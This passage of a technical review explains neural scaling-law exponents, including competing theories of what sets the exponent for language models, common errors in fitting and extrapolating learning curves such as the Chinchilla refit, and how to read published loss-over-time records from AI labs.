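Bordelon and colleagues tested the formula on deep networks that learned artificial functions, and it predicted the slopes accurately for both easy and hard tasks. It was also accurate for a network trained on a million generated images of digits, where q was 0.3. On CIFAR-5M, a similarly enlarged set of small photographs, the loss fell as predicted at first, then faster. In a small language model, feature learning roughly doubled the exponent, although the theory assumes squared error and the model was trained with cross-entropy.

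In these experiments, the number of examples seen grew in proportion to training time, so χ also describes how the loss falls with the amount of data read in a single pass. A learning curve for networks trained to convergence on datasets of different sizes is another matter. When Bordelon and colleagues let their model reuse a fixed dataset until training finished, learning the features did not change the exponent for dataset size. The curvatures they measured for CIFAR-5M (a ≈ 2 and q ≈ 0.075) imply these predictions:

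| Resource that grows | Exponent with fixed features | Exponent with learned features |
|---|---|---|
| Training time, with fresh examples | 0.075 | 0.14 |
| Size of a reused dataset, after full training | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The model only combines and rescales its initial features, so the number of directions that a given dataset can determine does not change. Real networks can form features outside this set. Bahri and colleagues found that fully trained networks had significantly larger data exponents on real images than models with fixed features. Predictions from the initial features can therefore be too pessimistic about improvement with more data, as well as with more training time, but the formula for χ does not give how far off they are for data.

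### Force fields with built-in symmetry

If the exponent depends on how hard a task is for a given network, building knowledge of the task into the network could make the curve steeper. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, 2025) tested this on networks that predict the energy of a molecule and the force on each atom. Rotating the molecule leaves its energy unchanged and rotates the forces with it. An ordinary network has to learn this from examples, while an equivariant network's design guarantees it.

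They trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million molecules. All four pass information between neighbouring atoms, but they represent geometry in different ways:

| Network | How it represents geometry | Data exponent | Model-size exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | positions, with no built-in symmetry | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| EGNN | vectors that rotate with the molecule | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| GemNet-OC | distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.50 | 0.52 |
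| eSEN | more detailed quantities that rotate with it | 0.75 | 0.82 |

Doubling the data cuts the loss by 19% for the unconstrained network and by 41% for eSEN. In Baidu's 2017 experiments, by contrast, changing the network design shifted the curve but barely changed its slope.

The data exponents come from test losses recorded during single passes through the data, so they combine the effects of more examples and longer training. The loss measures absolute rather than squared errors, so the 1/n law corresponds to an exponent of 0.5 here. The exponent of 0.75 is steeper, which is possible because the energies and forces come from a deterministic calculation and contain almost no random noise.

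Ngo and Ravanbakhsh doubt that symmetry helps merely by lowering the dimension of the data. The molecules average about 27 atoms, or 81 coordinates, and rotations account for only three dimensions. If the exponent is proportional to 1/d, going from 81 dimensions to 78 would raise it by about 4%, but the measured exponent more than doubled. The true dimension of the data could be far below 81, in which case removing three would matter more. But EGNN, GemNet-OC and eSEN all respect the same rotations, and their exponents range from 0.39 to 0.75, so the way a network represents geometry must matter too.

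Teaching the symmetry through training was less effective. When Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also trained the unconstrained network on five random rotations of each molecule, its data exponent rose only slightly. Its model-size exponent fell, and the exponent for total computation stayed at about 0.14, compared with 0.40 for eSEN. In another test, they trained the unconstrained network on 1% of the molecules for 100 passes, and it eventually overfitted and stopped following the power law. Adding random rotations restored its usual slope but did not improve it.

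The four networks differ in more than their symmetry, so it is hard to tell what made the curves steeper. A more direct comparison, within eSEN, found that allowing the network to represent finer angular detail increased its exponent for computation. An earlier study by Brehmer and colleagues, on a different geometric task, also found larger data exponents for equivariant networks, but it found larger model-size exponents for unconstrained ones. The advantage of equivariant networks in model size may therefore depend on the task.

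## Predicting the exponent for language models

If the exponent depends on how strong the weak patterns in the data are, researchers should be able to calculate it from the data before measuring a learning curve. Cagnetta and colleagues tried this with two text datasets, and their predictions were roughly right. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue instead that the exponent is about one third for any ordinary text because of how language models turn scores into probabilities. The evidence does not yet settle the dispute, partly because the two theories are based on different kinds of curve.

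### From the statistics of text to an exponent

A language model predicts each token from the tokens before it. Cagnetta and colleagues assume that the amount of training data limits how many of those earlier tokens the model can use. They calculate this limit from how correlations between tokens weaken with distance.

The analysis compares how often each pair of tokens occurs r positions apart with how often it would occur by chance. The differences form a matrix with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. Its largest singular value measures the strongest correlation at that distance and falls roughly as r^−κ.

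A model cannot use a correlation that it cannot tell apart from chance. Frequencies estimated from n training tokens have random errors of order n^−1/2, as with the coin flips. A correlation of strength r^−κ therefore stands out only if r^−κ is larger than n^−1/2, so the usable context is about

r* = n^(1/(2κ))

The next step is to work out what a longer context is worth. Let H_r be the conditional entropy, the lowest average cross-entropy that any predictor could reach from the previous r tokens. As r grows, H_r falls towards a floor, and Cagnetta and colleagues assume that the distance from the floor shrinks as r^−γ. If a model makes good use of its usable context, its excess loss is proportional to (r*)^−γ, which gives

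β = γ/(2κ)

In TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, γ is 0.325 and κ is 0.88. A model needs 3.4 times as much training text to use context from twice as far back, which lowers its excess loss by 20%. Doubling the training text lowers the excess loss by 12%.

The formula fails for a model that is slow to learn from nearby tokens. If the loss from using them poorly falls only as n^−δ, the smaller of δ and γ/(2κ) determines the slope. Cagnetta and colleagues expect shallow networks and models with fixed features to have this problem. Their own network did not have it, since its loss approached the floor faster than n^−0.185 for contexts of up to 12 tokens.

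### Predicted and measured slopes

To test the formula, they trained networks modelled on OpenAI's GPT-2 and Meta's LLaMA, tuning the training settings at each data size. The GPT-2-style networks had about 98 million weights for TinyStories and up to 600 million for WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They measured the exponents by fitting straight lines to the lowest losses on a log-log plot.

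| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy exponent γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Correlation exponent κ | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted β | 0.172–0.198 | 0.116–0.166 |
| Measured, 5 smallest data sizes | 0.177–0.195 | 0.132–0.155 |
| Measured, 8 smallest data sizes | 0.173–0.185 | 0.147–0.161 |
| Measured, 12 smallest data sizes | 0.149–0.175 | |

(The predicted ranges extend one standard error either way, and the measured ones are 95% intervals.)

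With five or eight data sizes, the TinyStories curve is steeper than the WikiText curve, as predicted. Including larger TinyStories datasets lowers the fitted slope until its range overlaps the prediction for WikiText. Cagnetta and colleagues expect the formula to fail at large n, when the usable context approaches the longest context a network accepts.

They did not train a LLaMA-style network on WikiText. On TinyStories, they report that the LLaMA-style network's learning curve is compatible with an exponent of 0.185, but the network fit the theory less well in a more detailed test. The theory predicts that the losses at different context lengths all follow one curve after rescaling the data by r^(2κ) and the loss by r^−γ. For the GPT-2-style networks, the curves matched with the measured κ of 0.88. For the LLaMA-style network, they matched best with κ at about 0.65, which would put β at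 0.25.

The prediction also depends on a trained network, because there are far too many possible contexts to estimate H_r by counting. Cagnetta and colleagues instead estimated γ from the losses of a network trained on their largest dataset. For WikiText, only the first three points of that curve had settled enough to use. Other designs, including Mamba, which is not a transformer, gave similar curves, so γ seems to be a property of the text. But to predict a learning curve this way, an engineer would first have to train a network on the largest dataset, which is the most expensive run.

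Another problem is that the straight-line fits and the estimate of γ both use the total loss, with no floor subtracted. This barely affects the comparison, because a floor flattens both curves by about the same factor. But β, the exponent of the excess loss, could be much larger than the fitted slope. If the floor made up 40% of the loss, a slope of 0.185 would mean a β of 0.31.

A different measurement supports this suspicion. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (2026) estimates how much information a window of text carries about the next window of the same length. This quantity should grow as window length to the power 1 − γ, and the floor cancels out of it. The measured powers are 0.60 to 0.66 for books and 0.56 to 0.63 for scientific papers, so γ would be between 0.34 and 0.44. The difference from Cagnetta and colleagues' values may also come from the choice of texts.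 *Self-similar Organization* also finds that predictions keep improving over twelve doublings of context length. The usable context in the learning-curve experiments reached only a few tens of tokens, whereas the largest language models accept more than 100,000.

### An exact match on artificial data

Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Frontiers*, calculate the exponent from a single property of the data. They treat a task as a list of separate patterns and assume that the k-th most common has a frequency proportional to k^−α. If a network learns only the patterns that appear in its training set, then

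β = (α − 1)/α

This is Hutter's result for rare items in different notation. Zou and colleagues also prove that the exponent stays the same if a network has to see each pattern several times before learning it. Their measurements agree closely with the formula:

| Tail index α | Predicted β | Measured β |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.231 | 0.240 |
| 1.5 | 0.333 | 0.340 |
| 1.7 | 0.412 | 0.430 |
| 1.9 | 0.474 | 0.490 |
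| 2.1 | 0.524 | 0.550 |

However, Zou and colleagues used artificial data, not language. They created 1,000 tokens, chose their frequencies, and trained a two-layer network with squared error to reproduce each token it received. The training sets had 1,000 to 100,000 samples. The tokens had nothing in common, so the task met the theory's main assumption by design.

Each network made ten passes through its training set, so networks with more data also trained for more steps. In a separate test with fresh samples at every step, the exponent for the number of steps was only about 0.15 at α = 1.5. The networks evidently also needed many examples of each token. At α = 1.3, a set of 100,000 samples contains nearly all 1,000 tokens, so a learner that needed only one example of each would have almost no error left, and its exponent would be much larger than 0.240.

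The formula can predict β for real text only if someone identifies the patterns and measures α independently. Single words can't serve as the patterns, because their frequencies would make β about 0, as in Hutter's test on a book. A β of 0.185 would require an α of 1.23, and a β of one third would require an α of 1.5.

### Power-law curves without power laws in the data

Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, asked whether the data need to contain a power law for the loss to follow one. They generated a random graph of about 8,000 nodes and 50,000 links, then trained small transformers to predict the next position of a walker that moves to a randomly chosen neighbour at each step. The nodes have similar numbers of neighbours and the correlations along a walk fade exponentially, so the data contain no power law. The excess loss still fell roughly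 as n^−0.75, and a power law fitted the curves far better than an exponential did.

A program that counted the walker's moves would eventually follow the 1/n law. The transformers improved more slowly, so the shallow slope probably comes from the networks or their training. Each transformer read its data only once, so one with less data was also trained for less time.

Barkeshli and colleagues then moved towards real language in stages. They generated text from a bigram model, in which each token depends only on the one before it, and from transformers with one or two layers. They trained two-layer transformers on each kind of text:

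| Training data | Exponent for data | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 0.75 | 1.03 |
| Bigram text | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Real web text | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

The exponent for data is almost the same for bigram text as for real text. This does not fit well with Cagnetta and colleagues' view that most of the improvement comes from longer usable contexts, because in bigram text only the last token helps predict the next one. The exponents may be similar because bigram text keeps the very unequal word frequencies of real text. The exponent for model size, however, halves as the text becomes more realistic, which conflicts with Liu and Gore's claim that the data do not affect the exponents.

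Both comparisons come from shallow networks with a context of only 50 tokens. The random-walk result shows that a power-law curve is weak evidence for power laws in the data, but it does not show what determines the slope for text.

Barkeshli and colleagues included a floor when fitting every curve, which may explain much of the gap between the exponent of 0.5 they reported for real text and the 0.14 to 0.19 that Cagnetta and colleagues reported. In one example from Barkeshli and colleagues, leaving out the floor nearly halved the exponent for model size.

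### How softmax could fix the exponent at one third

*Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives a power law from the softmax, the function that turns a language model's scores for the possible next tokens into probabilities. Suppose a network has learned scores in the right proportions, but their overall size, s, is too small. The network has to increase s to make confident predictions.

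If the right token leads its nearest rival by a wide margin, a moderate s is enough to make the loss negligible. The remaining loss comes from inputs where two tokens have nearly equal scores. The share of inputs that are still too close to call is proportional to 1/s, so the average loss is about c/s for some constant c. The gradient is then c/s² in size, and gradient descent increases s at a rate proportional to it:

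ds/dt ∝ 1/s², so s ∝ t^(1/3) and loss ∝ 1/s ∝ t^−1/3

Here t is training time, measured as the number of steps weighted by their size. Halving the excess loss requires training eight times as long. The data affect the constant c but not the exponent, as long as the correct probabilities are peaked, meaning mostly concentrated on a few tokens. The power law ends when s gets close to its correct value. Liu and colleagues estimate from the Chinchilla study's loss floor of 1.69 that real text is peaked enough for the law to apply.

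Liu and colleagues tested the prediction on Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published copies saved during training. With a loss floor fitted to each run, the exponents for four of the models, from 70 million to 12 billion weights, were between 0.31 and 0.37. At first the scores also grew roughly as t^(1/3), but later they stopped growing while the loss kept falling at the same rate. Liu and colleagues suggest that by then the weights were changing in direction rather than size. They observed this in a simple network too, but have not derived the exponent for it.

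The Pythia results are training curves, each from a single run. To get a learning curve, Liu and Gore point out that a language model usually reads its training text only once, so the amount of text is roughly proportional to training time. They combine this with earlier results on network shape:

| What grows | Exponent | Proposed reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | 1/3 | softmax has to match peaked probabilities |
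| Training data, read once | 1/3 | training time grows in proportion |
| Width | 1 | features interfere less when they share more dimensions |
| Depth | 1 | more layers average out more errors |
| Number of weights, at the best shape | 1/3 | weights grow as width² × depth |

Changes to the data or the design should then affect only the coefficients of these power laws. Liu and Gore fixed the exponents in advance and fitted the power laws to the Chinchilla results and to another family of models, Farseer. The fits were good, but the two earlier fits to the Chinchilla data gave data exponents on either side of one third. When Barkeshli and colleagues fitted each model size separately, most exponents were between 0.3 and 0.6, with an average of 0.41.

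### Whether data or architecture sets the exponent

Liu and Gore suggest that Cagnetta and colleagues' low exponents describe an early stage of training, when a network's predictions are still flat. This is unlikely, because Cagnetta and colleagues trained each network for at least eight passes over its training data and chose the settings that gave the lowest loss on new text. Their networks were limited by data rather than training time, but a model that reads its text once may be limited by training time first.

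The two theories could therefore both be right, but only over a limited range. The loss after one pass over a text should not be lower than the loss after full training on the same text. If the exponent after full training really is 0.19 or less, the single-pass curve cannot keep falling as n^−1/3 and must eventually become as shallow as the full-training curve. If the true exponent is closer to one third, and the missing floor made it look smaller, this conflict disappears.

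Evidence from other tasks suggests that neither data nor architecture determines the exponent alone. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found that the data exponent of molecular force fields depends on the network's architecture. This does not contradict Liu and Gore, because those networks have no softmax output. In *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, Enoch and Dohmatob (2026) derive a relation between loss and width that depends on how unequal the word frequencies are. The relation closely matches experiments on two collections of text. This counts against a universal exponent for width, although their model uses fixed random features, unlike a real language model.

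*Coupled Scaling* (Wang, 2026) compares earlier studies that changed the network or its training. In machine translation, Bansal and colleagues (2022) found that the exponent for data stayed mostly the same when they changed the architecture or added noise. In artificial languages with a hierarchical grammar, convolutional networks improved faster than transformers because their structure matched the grammar's.

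The theories make different predictions about what would happen to a learning curve under controlled changes:

| Change | Cagnetta and colleagues | Zou and colleagues | Liu and Gore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlations fade faster with distance | β falls | no change | no change |
| Rare patterns make up more of the data | β changes only if γ or κ does | β falls | no change |
| The correct probabilities become flat | β changes only if γ or κ does | no change | β need not be 1/3 |
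| Training continues on the same text | the amount of text limits the loss | the amount of text limits the loss | loss keeps falling if the text is varied enough |

The predicted exponents for TinyStories and WikiText differ by only 0.04, which is too little for a decisive test. Artificial languages would be more useful, because their designers can adjust γ and κ separately. Researchers could design one language with a predicted β of 0.1 and another with 0.5. They could then train networks on datasets of many sizes from each language, both in a single pass and until further training no longer helps, and fit a floor to each learning curve.

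If Cagnetta and colleagues are right, full training should give an exponent of 0.1 in the first language and 0.5 in the second. Liu and Gore's theory implies an exponent of about one third for a single pass in both languages, provided the correct probabilities are peaked. The first language is the critical test, because a single-pass exponent that stayed at one third over a wide range of data sizes would rule out an exponent of 0.1 after full training. In the second language, exponents of one third after one pass and 0.5 after full training would fit both theories.

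Wang proposes comparing two kinds of network on two tasks to test whether the architecture also affects the exponent. If one network has the larger exponent on the first task and the other on the second, the exponent depends on how well the network suits the data, and no measurement of the text alone could predict it.

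## Fitting a learning curve and extrapolating it

Researchers estimate the exponent, β, by fitting a formula to measured losses, and a mistake in the measurement or the fit can change the estimate as much as any of the mechanisms described so far. The irreducible loss, L∞, is a common source of error because researchers can't observe it directly and must estimate it from the same few points as β.

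Suppose the true excess loss halves with every doubling of the data, which is a slope of −1. If an analyst sets L∞ too low by 0.2, every excess comes out 0.2 too high. If the analyst sets it too high by 0.1, every excess comes out 0.1 too low. The slopes become:

| True excess before and after doubling | L∞ correct | L∞ 0.2 too low | L∞ 0.1 too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 → 0.40 | −1 | −0.74 | −1.22 |
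| 0.40 → 0.20 | −1 | −0.58 | −1.58 |
| 0.20 → 0.10 | −1 | −0.42 | infinite |

The slope becomes less accurate further down the table because the error in L∞ stays the same while the excess loss shrinks. On a log-log plot, an estimate of L∞ that is too low makes a straight line level off, and one that is too high makes it bend downward. Such a bend can reveal the error, but real learning curves also bend for other reasons.

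Three data sizes in equal ratios give an estimate without any guess at L∞, because L∞ cancels when one loss is subtracted from another. Suppose the losses are 2.40, 2.20 and 2.10 after 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 examples. The first fourfold increase removes 0.20 and the next removes 0.10, so each one halves the excess. That makes β 0.5 and L∞ 2.00. A small error in the last loss changes the answer considerably:

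| Last measured loss | β | L∞ | Predicted loss at 256,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.09 | 0.43 | 1.96 | 2.00 |
| 2.10 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 2.03 |
| 2.11 | 0.58 | 2.04 | 2.05 |

If one measured loss is off by half a percent, the fitted exponent shifts by about 15%, but the predicted loss for 16 times as much data shifts by little more than 1%. A fit can therefore predict the loss well and still estimate the exponent poorly.

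### Other causes of a wrong slope

Random errors matter most when the data sizes are close together. If each excess loss has an independent error of 5%, the slope between two points has a standard error of 0.10 when one training set is twice the size of the other, and 0.015 when it is 100 times the size. A narrow range can also cover only a bend in the curve. Müller and colleagues saw the loss fall faster than 1/n only at medium data sizes, so a power law fitted there would underestimate the loss at larger sizes.

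A model that is too small for the data has a higher loss floor than a larger model would. According to the formula that Besiroglu and colleagues refitted to the Chinchilla data, a language model with 100 million weights cannot get below a loss of 2.61, however much text it is trained on, whereas the floor for a model of unlimited size is 1.82. Subtracting 1.82 instead of 2.61 from the small model's losses changes the slope between 10 and 100 billion tokens from −0.37 to −0.10.

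Training settings such as the learning rate can make the fitted slope too steep or too shallow. Viering and Loog warn that the best settings depend strongly on the training set size n, so tuning them only once gives a suboptimal curve. Suppose the true excess loss falls from 0.40 to 0.20 when the data double, a log-log slope of −1, and that poor settings add 0.05 to the loss. If an engineer tunes the network only on the smaller training set, the second value rises to 0.25 and the slope becomes −0.68. If the engineer tunes it only on the larger set, the first value rises to 0.45 and the slope becomes −1.17.

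Stopping training before the loss has settled has a similar effect. If incomplete training adds 0.05 to the loss at both sizes, the slope is −0.85. But if every network makes the same number of passes through its training set, the networks with the least data take the fewest steps and may be furthest from finished, which would make the curve too steep.

Repeated data cause trouble when every network processes the same total amount of text, because the smallest training sets then go through the most repetitions. Muennighoff and colleagues proposed a formula for this in 2023, which Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, compare with their own. If a model reads U tokens once and then repeats them R more times, they are worth about as much as

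U·(1 + r(1 − e^(−R/r)))

fresh tokens, where r is a constant fitted to the data. The first few repetitions are worth nearly as much as new text, but no number of repetitions is worth more than r times the original.

If r is 15, for example, forty passes through a billion tokens are equivalent to 14.9 billion fresh tokens, and four passes through ten billion are equivalent to 37.2 billion. Both runs process 40 billion tokens. The second has ten times as much distinct text, but its effective amount is only 2.5 times as large. If β is 0.366, the measured slope is about −0.15. Under this formula, giving every network the same number of passes avoids the distortion, because effective size then grows in proportion to U. The formula leaves out overfitting, which can make the test loss rise after many repetitions.

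Plotting the error rate instead of the loss also changes the slope. In Baidu's 2017 experiments, the same image networks had different exponents for their first guess and for their best five. One reason is that a classifier with ten equally common classes rarely does worse than random guessing, which is wrong 90% of the time. Caballero and colleagues represent such a ceiling with the formula error = 1/(1/u + 1/0.9), where u is a quantity that would follow a power law if there were no ceiling. If u halves each time the training data doubles, its exponent is 1. As u falls from 0.90 to 0.45, the error falls from 45% to 30%, a slope of −0.58. As u falls from 0.09 to 0.045, the slope is −0.93. The error curve seems to steepen, although the exponent of u hasn't changed.

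### What a wrong exponent costs

Cutting the excess loss to a tenth takes 10^(1/β) times as much data, so a modest mistake in β becomes a very large one in the amount of data:

| Exponent β | Data needed for a tenfold cut in excess loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times as much |
| 0.5 | 100 times as much |
| 0.366 | about 540 times as much |
| 0.3 | about 2,150 times as much |
| 0.285 | about 3,200 times as much |

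If β is really 0.3, collecting ten times as much data will only halve the excess, rather than cut it tenfold as the 1/n law predicts. For Hoffmann and colleagues' Chinchilla study, the original fit gave an exponent of 0.285, and a refit gave 0.366.

Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the curve to losses they had read off the colours of points in a published figure, with an accuracy of about 0.01. They left out five runs with very few tokens per weight, which the formula fitted badly. The original curve missed the remaining points by far more than chance would allow, and they found two reasons. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the printed paper, which makes the data term about 13% too large at 100 billion tokens. Their fitting program had also averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up, which made the quantity being minimised so small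 that the program stopped before reaching the best fit.

The early stop also made the error bars too narrow. The ratio β/(α + β), where α is the exponent for model size, determines how fast a model should grow with the computing budget. Hoffmann and colleagues gave this ratio a confidence interval of 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues found an interval about 50 times as wide and calculated that the published one would have required some 600,000 training runs, while the original study had fewer than 500.

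Even the refitted exponent has a standard error of 0.02. Moving it by one standard error changes the data needed for a tenfold cut from 540 times as much to 390 or 780 times as much. The coefficient of the data term is far less certain, at 2,085 with a standard error of 1,293, because a larger coefficient can compensate for a larger exponent.

The two Chinchilla formulas nevertheless agree closely on the loss of ordinary models. For a billion weights and 20 billion tokens, both give 2.53. For the Chinchilla model itself, with 70 billion weights and about 1.4 trillion tokens, the original gives 1.92 and the refit 1.97. They disagree much more about how much of that loss further data could remove: 0.14 according to the original and 0.075 according to the refit. The original also implies training on about 70 tokens per weight at this scale, while the refit implies about 20, the ratio Hoffmann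 and colleagues actually used.

### Fitting training and test error together

Extrapolation was at first a way to save computing time. Cortes, Jackel and colleagues (1993), in *Learning Curves*, wanted to pick out promising classifiers without training the poor ones on an entire database. To do so, they fitted the training error along with the test error. In its simplest form, the method assumes that the two approach the same limit at the same rate, one from above and the other from below:

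test error = a + b·n^−β

training error = a − b·n^−β

The average of the test and training errors is then a, and half their difference is b·n^−β. Suppose the test error is 40% and the training error 20% after 1,000 examples, and they are 35% and 25% after 2,000. The average is 30% both times, so a is 30%. The difference halves from 20 points to 10 when the data doubles, so β is 1. Two data sizes are enough to find the limit a, whereas a fit to the test error alone needs at least three.

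The 1/n law predicts this symmetry for the loss, but the symmetry fails when a network is large enough to fit its training set exactly. The training error is then zero at every training set size, so the midpoint between training and test error is half the test error. This midpoint keeps falling as the data grow and can't be used to estimate the limit. A constant midpoint across training set sizes is therefore a useful sign that the method applies.

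### The power law with a floor

Hoiem and colleagues tested how well the usual formula, a power law plus a constant, predicts errors that it was not fitted to. They used 16 image classifiers and training sets of 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400 images for each class of CIFAR-100. They fitted each formula to four of the sizes and predicted the error rate at the fifth. The typical mistakes, in percentage points, were:

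| Formula for the error | Predicting 25 images | Predicting 400 images | Average over all five sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant plus power law, β free | 2.40 | 0.85 | 1.04 |
| Same, with β fixed at 0.5 | 3.41 | 1.21 | 1.42 |
| β fixed at 0.5, extra term in 1/n | 2.89 | 0.94 | 1.16 |
| β free, extra term in n^−2β | 3.46 | 1.00 | 1.30 |

The last formula contains the first as a special case and fitted the points slightly more closely, but it predicted the missing points less well. With only four sizes to fit, the extra term mostly lets the curve fit noise. The formula with β fixed at 0.5, the value in most bounds on classification error, did worst on average.

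The weight given to noisy measurements also affects the prediction. Hoiem and colleagues split the variance of each measured error into a constant part, due to the random starting weights and the training process, and a part that falls as 1/n, due to the choice of training examples. They gave less weight to training-set sizes with noisier measurements. When they weighted every measurement equally, the predicted error at 400 images was off by 1.26 points instead of 0.85.

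Extrapolating from 200 images to 400 only doubles the amount of data. In a more demanding test, a network was trained on photographs of places, and curves were fitted to its errors at four training set sizes, up to 400 images per class. The fit was repeated 100 times with slightly different errors drawn from the measured spread. The power law plus a constant best predicted the error at 1,600 images, but its estimate of the error with unlimited data varied widely from one fit to the next.

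Hoiem and colleagues therefore advise against comparing the exponents or floors of different networks. They report the error at the full dataset size and a measure they call data-reliance, which is how strongly the error depends on the amount of data near that size. Four times as much data should lower the error by half the data-reliance, and a quarter as much should raise it by the full data-reliance. For example, a network with an error of 30% and a data-reliance of 10 points would have an error of about 25% with four times the data. This is a local approximation, so it becomes less reliable further from the full dataset size.

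The fitting program searched only for exponents between 0.01 and 0.99, so it could not have found a curve that falls as fast as 1/n.

### Formulas that allow bends

A power law with a floor has a single exponent at every data size. The broken neural scaling law, which Caballero published with other colleagues in 2023, allows the exponent to change. With one bend, it can be written as

L(n) = L∞ + b·n^(−c₀)·(1 + (n/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

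The excess falls with exponent c₀ when there are far fewer than d examples, and with exponent c₀ + c₁ when there are far more. The number f determines how gradual the change is. About four fifths of the change happens while the number of examples grows by a factor of 100^f, which is 100 if f is 1 and 1.6 if f is 0.1.

The corrected 1/n law, p/(2n) + A/n², is a curve of this kind. Its exponent changes from 2 to 1, f is 1, and it bends at 2A/p examples, which was 500 in the illustration with 108 weights. A sum of two power laws always has this form with f equal to 1, so its bends are gradual. The general formula can also describe sharper bends, such as those that occur when a network suddenly learns an important feature.

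A power law with a floor has three adjustable numbers, and each bend adds three more that must be estimated from the data. A bend that lies wholly beyond the largest training set doesn't affect the measurements, so no formula can locate it from them alone. If the bend has only just begun, many combinations of d, f and c₁ will fit about equally well but predict different errors for larger training sets.

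*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* extends the formula to several quantities, including model size, dataset size, training steps and learning rate. Some terms depend on one quantity and describe the loss when only that quantity is in short supply, like the separate terms for model size and data in the Chinchilla formula. Others depend on several quantities together, so a larger model can shift the data size at which the curve bends. Further terms represent ceilings, such as the loss from random guessing, and the harm done by overfitting or too high a learning rate. The formula can therefore describe a loss that rises and then falls, which the Chinchilla formula cannot.

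Caballero and colleagues tested the formula on varied tasks and network designs, each time holding some measurements back from the fit and comparing them with the predictions. They report considerably more accurate extrapolations than those from the Chinchilla formula and the one by Muennighoff and colleagues, including one that reached about ten times beyond the fitted range in several quantities at once. They also tested three simpler versions with some terms removed to find out which parts of the formula mattered.

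The argument for the unified formula is that including more relevant quantities can only make predictions more accurate, since extra information never increases the uncertainty about an outcome. This holds for an ideal predictor that knows how all the quantities are related. With a limited number of training runs, however, every added term has to be estimated, and tests by Hoiem and colleagues show that one extra term can already make predictions worse. The unified formula is therefore best suited to large grids of runs that vary several quantities. A single learning curve with five or six points can support only about three adjustable numbers.

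### Loss over calendar time

Companies that train large language models rarely publish learning curves, but in November 2026 OpenAI released a record of the losses its models had reached since GPT-3.5. The loss is the average cross-entropy per token, also called log-perplexity. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposes it as a measure that developers could share and use in safety standards.

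overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that produced groundbreaking mathematics. All the measurements use the same held-out set of OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the record for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

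A learning curve with a fixed exponent might seem to rule this out. If the amount of data grew by the same factor every year, each year's improvement would be smaller than the last. But the horizontal axis of OpenAI's chart is time, and on a learning curve it is n. When only the data change, the loss falls each year by about

β × excess loss × yearly increase in ln n

With the same exponent and the same excess loss, making the loss fall seven times as fast only requires the data to grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year instead of 1.2.

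In practice, model size, computing power and training methods changed as well. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offers an explanation that requires no new law: OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research and much more computing power within a few months. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but considers it the default explanation and criticises METR for leaving it out.

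Better data can also lower the loss without any increase in n. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of public datasets and training recipes from each year between 2019 and 2025. Newer datasets made training 12 times as compute-efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as compute-efficient. They compared the models on benchmark questions because losses are hard to compare between models trained on different text. Their models were far smaller than OpenAI's, so the figures may not hold at that scale. But a company that cleans its data while collecting more moves from one learning curve to another, so a line fitted through its successive models follows neither curve.

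Part of the change of pace could come from the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, with GPT-4o. If a new tokenizer splits the same code into 10% fewer tokens, a model that predicts the code equally well has an 11% higher loss per token, so 0.90 becomes 1.00. If the chart does not correct for this, it may not show some real progress made before 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI itself describes the held-out set as small.

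Even knowing how much data each model used would not be enough to test an exponent, because L∞ for this code is unknown. Suppose the loss falls from 0.90 by 0.156 in a year and β is 0.366. That drop requires about seven times as much effective data if L∞ is 0.6, but only 2.3 times as much if L∞ is 0.3.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, December 2026) presents a similar record for Anthropic, in which the loss also falls over time. Kaplan writes that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Such forecasts are most reliable when the training recipe stays the same, but the recipe changes across a company's successive models. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training computation. This would remove the effect of delays between models, but it would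 still combine the effects of data, model size and methods. Measuring a data exponent requires models that differ only in how much of the same data they trained on.

### How to extrapolate with care

An engineer who can run such a series can avoid most of these mistakes by working in the following order.

1. Plot the local slopes before fitting anything. Choose data sizes in equal ratios, tune the settings afresh at each size, and train until the loss has settled. Then take the difference between each loss and the next. For a power law these differences fall with the exponent β, whatever L∞ is, so their slope on a log-log plot should be constant. A steady drift in the slope is a sign of a bend, a model that is too small or a fault in training. The differences are noisier than the losses, so a single odd value means little.

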